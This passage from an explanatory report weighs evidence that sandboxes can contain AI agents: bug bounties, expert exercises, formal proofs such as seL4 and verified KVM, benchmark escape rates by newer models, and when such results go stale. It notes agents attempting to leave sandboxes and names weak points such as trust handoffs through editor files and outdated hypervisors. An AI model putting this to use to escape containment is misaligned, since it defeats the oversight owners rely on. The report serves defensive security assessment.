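The calculations remain useful for the narrower question of how often an agent that nobody has hijacked will try to leave its sandbox during normal work, because those attempts resemble past ones as long as the model and its tasks stay the same.

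### Bounties and expert attacks

A bounty programme pays people who adapt their attacks. Google has paid for dozens of exploits through its Linux kernel contest, which shows that skilled attackers who can reach much of the kernel should expect to succeed eventually. In 2024 Google started a similar programme for KVM, with up to $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine. Researchers book time on a test machine and attack it from inside a guest.

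A large reward that goes unclaimed for a year suggests that escapes cost more to find than the reward is worth. But few capable people may have tried, or someone may have found an escape and sold it elsewhere for more. The result can also go out of date as finding flaws gets cheaper. OpenAI's search found exploitable Linux flaws for a small fraction of what contests were paying, so a reward that nobody could profitably earn in 2024 may be easily profitable for someone with a 2026 model. Vercel's bounty produced a KVM zero-day within about two months.

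An unclaimed bounty is no evidence about anything its rules exclude. Google's KVM programme, for example, doesn't pay for flaws in QEMU, although some of the flaws in Dinaburg's last test were in QEMU. Hardly any bounty covers what a developer's editor does with an agent's files.

Expert exercises can cover such gaps because a team can study the whole setup and decide where to attack. Pillar's researchers found trust handoffs by working out which programs outside the sandbox used the agent's files. Neither a fuzzer nor SandboxEscapeBench would have found them. Exercises are therefore the best way to test the places where agent sandboxes have most often failed.

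When experts find no flaws in a sandbox, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they looked. A customer should ask how many people worked on the test and for how long, whether they had the source code, which versions they attacked, and which parts the vendor told them not to test. By late 2026, a team would also need to use a strong AI model to match what attackers can do.

### Formal proof

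A formal proof holds against an attacker who adapts, because it covers every possible input. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small kernel, do exactly what a written specification requires. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program and showed that a correctly configured seL4 isolates programs from one another.

An attacker can still target the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly, and Spectre was an attack on the hardware. The proofs also cover only seL4 itself. They don't cover Linux, which an agent that needs it would have to run on top of seL4, or mistakes in the configuration or the network proxy.

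Nobody has proved the whole of KVM correct. In 2021 researchers at Columbia University published a proof for a modified version on Arm processors. They moved the code that protects guests' memory into a small core and proved that the core keeps each guest's data private even if an attacker takes over the rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel. The proof does not cover processor side channels. In December 2025 Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small, formally verified component that separates customers' virtual machines on its newer servers.

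The Columbia design suits a cloud company, whose main worry is that one customer will read another's data. It would do less for a developer with a laptop, because the proof would still hold if an agent broke out of its virtual machine into the host's Linux, where the developer's files are. A buyer therefore needs to check exactly what the proof covers.

### When a result expires

Every test describes particular versions at a particular time, and some events make the result unreliable at once.

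| Event | Evidence that the owner can no longer rely on |
|---|---|
| A more capable model | Benchmark scores, failed expert attacks and unclaimed bounties |
| A new kernel or hypervisor version | Fuzzing of the code that changed; any proof that nobody has redone |
| A changed setting or newly allowed host | Configuration checks, and attacks on the old settings |
| A new editor extension or build tool | Conclusions about trust handoffs |
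| A better fuzzer | Estimates of what the old fuzzer had missed |

Of the changes that can make a sandbox test out of date, new models currently arrive fastest. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and announced Mythos Preview about four and a half months later. Over that period, success on SandboxEscapeBench rose from about half of attempts to 84%, partly because of a larger token limit. Anthropic says its later Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. A sandbox owner who last tested with a model from spring 2026 knows little about what a model from the following winter could do.

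A test result can also become outdated when the owner changes nothing. The makers of arrakis kept one version of Cloud Hypervisor for at least 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published twelve newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The software was the same at the end of that period as in a test done at the start, but attackers could now read about two ways to attack it.

Owners can't repeat every test each week. Configuration checks are quick enough to run at every start. Owners can have a model attack the sandbox after each major model release or change to the sandbox, and human experts can concentrate on whatever has changed since their last visit. A proof lasts longest because a cleverer attacker doesn't invalidate it, but it has to be redone whenever somebody edits the code.

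### Evidence for low and high stakes

How much evidence an owner needs depends on how much harm an escape could do. A student whose agent edits a copy of a public project on a spare computer with no passwords on it needs less than a company that runs agents for thousands of customers on shared servers. The table ranks the evidence by how much it should influence each of them, with 1 as the most useful. The order is a judgement based on where sandboxes have failed so far and what each test costs.

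| Evidence | Student | Company | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration checks | 1 | 4 | They catch the mistakes that models exploit most reliably, but no new flaws |
| Attacks by a current model | 2 | 3 | They are cheap and repeatable, but a clean record says little about a stronger attacker |
| Continuous fuzzing | 3 | 5 | It removes many flaws before anyone attacks, but misses policies and trust handoffs |
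| Bounties | 4 | 6 | They attract attackers who adapt, but only within the rules |
| Expert exercises | 5 | 1 | They can cover the whole arrangement, but cost the most to repeat |
| Formal proof | 6 | 2 | It holds against every attacker within its assumptions, but usually covers one small component |

The student can reasonably stop after the first row if the software is up to date. An escape would take an afternoon of reinstalling to fix, and the student can benefit from other people's fuzzing and bounties without having to judge them.

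The company needs configuration checks because one wrong setting can make every other result irrelevant, but they rank fourth because they don't justify much confidence by themselves. Expert exercises rank above proof because most known failures happened outside the isolation mechanism, where no existing proof applies. Once an exercise has dealt with the proxies, policies and trust handoffs, a proof of the remaining boundary is more useful than another exercise.

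Even together, these tests cannot currently show that a determined attacker will escape less than once in 10,000 sessions. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum and also restrict the container inside it. A company with other people's data on its servers should follow that advice even if its containers have passed every test, and also limit what an agent could reach after an escape.
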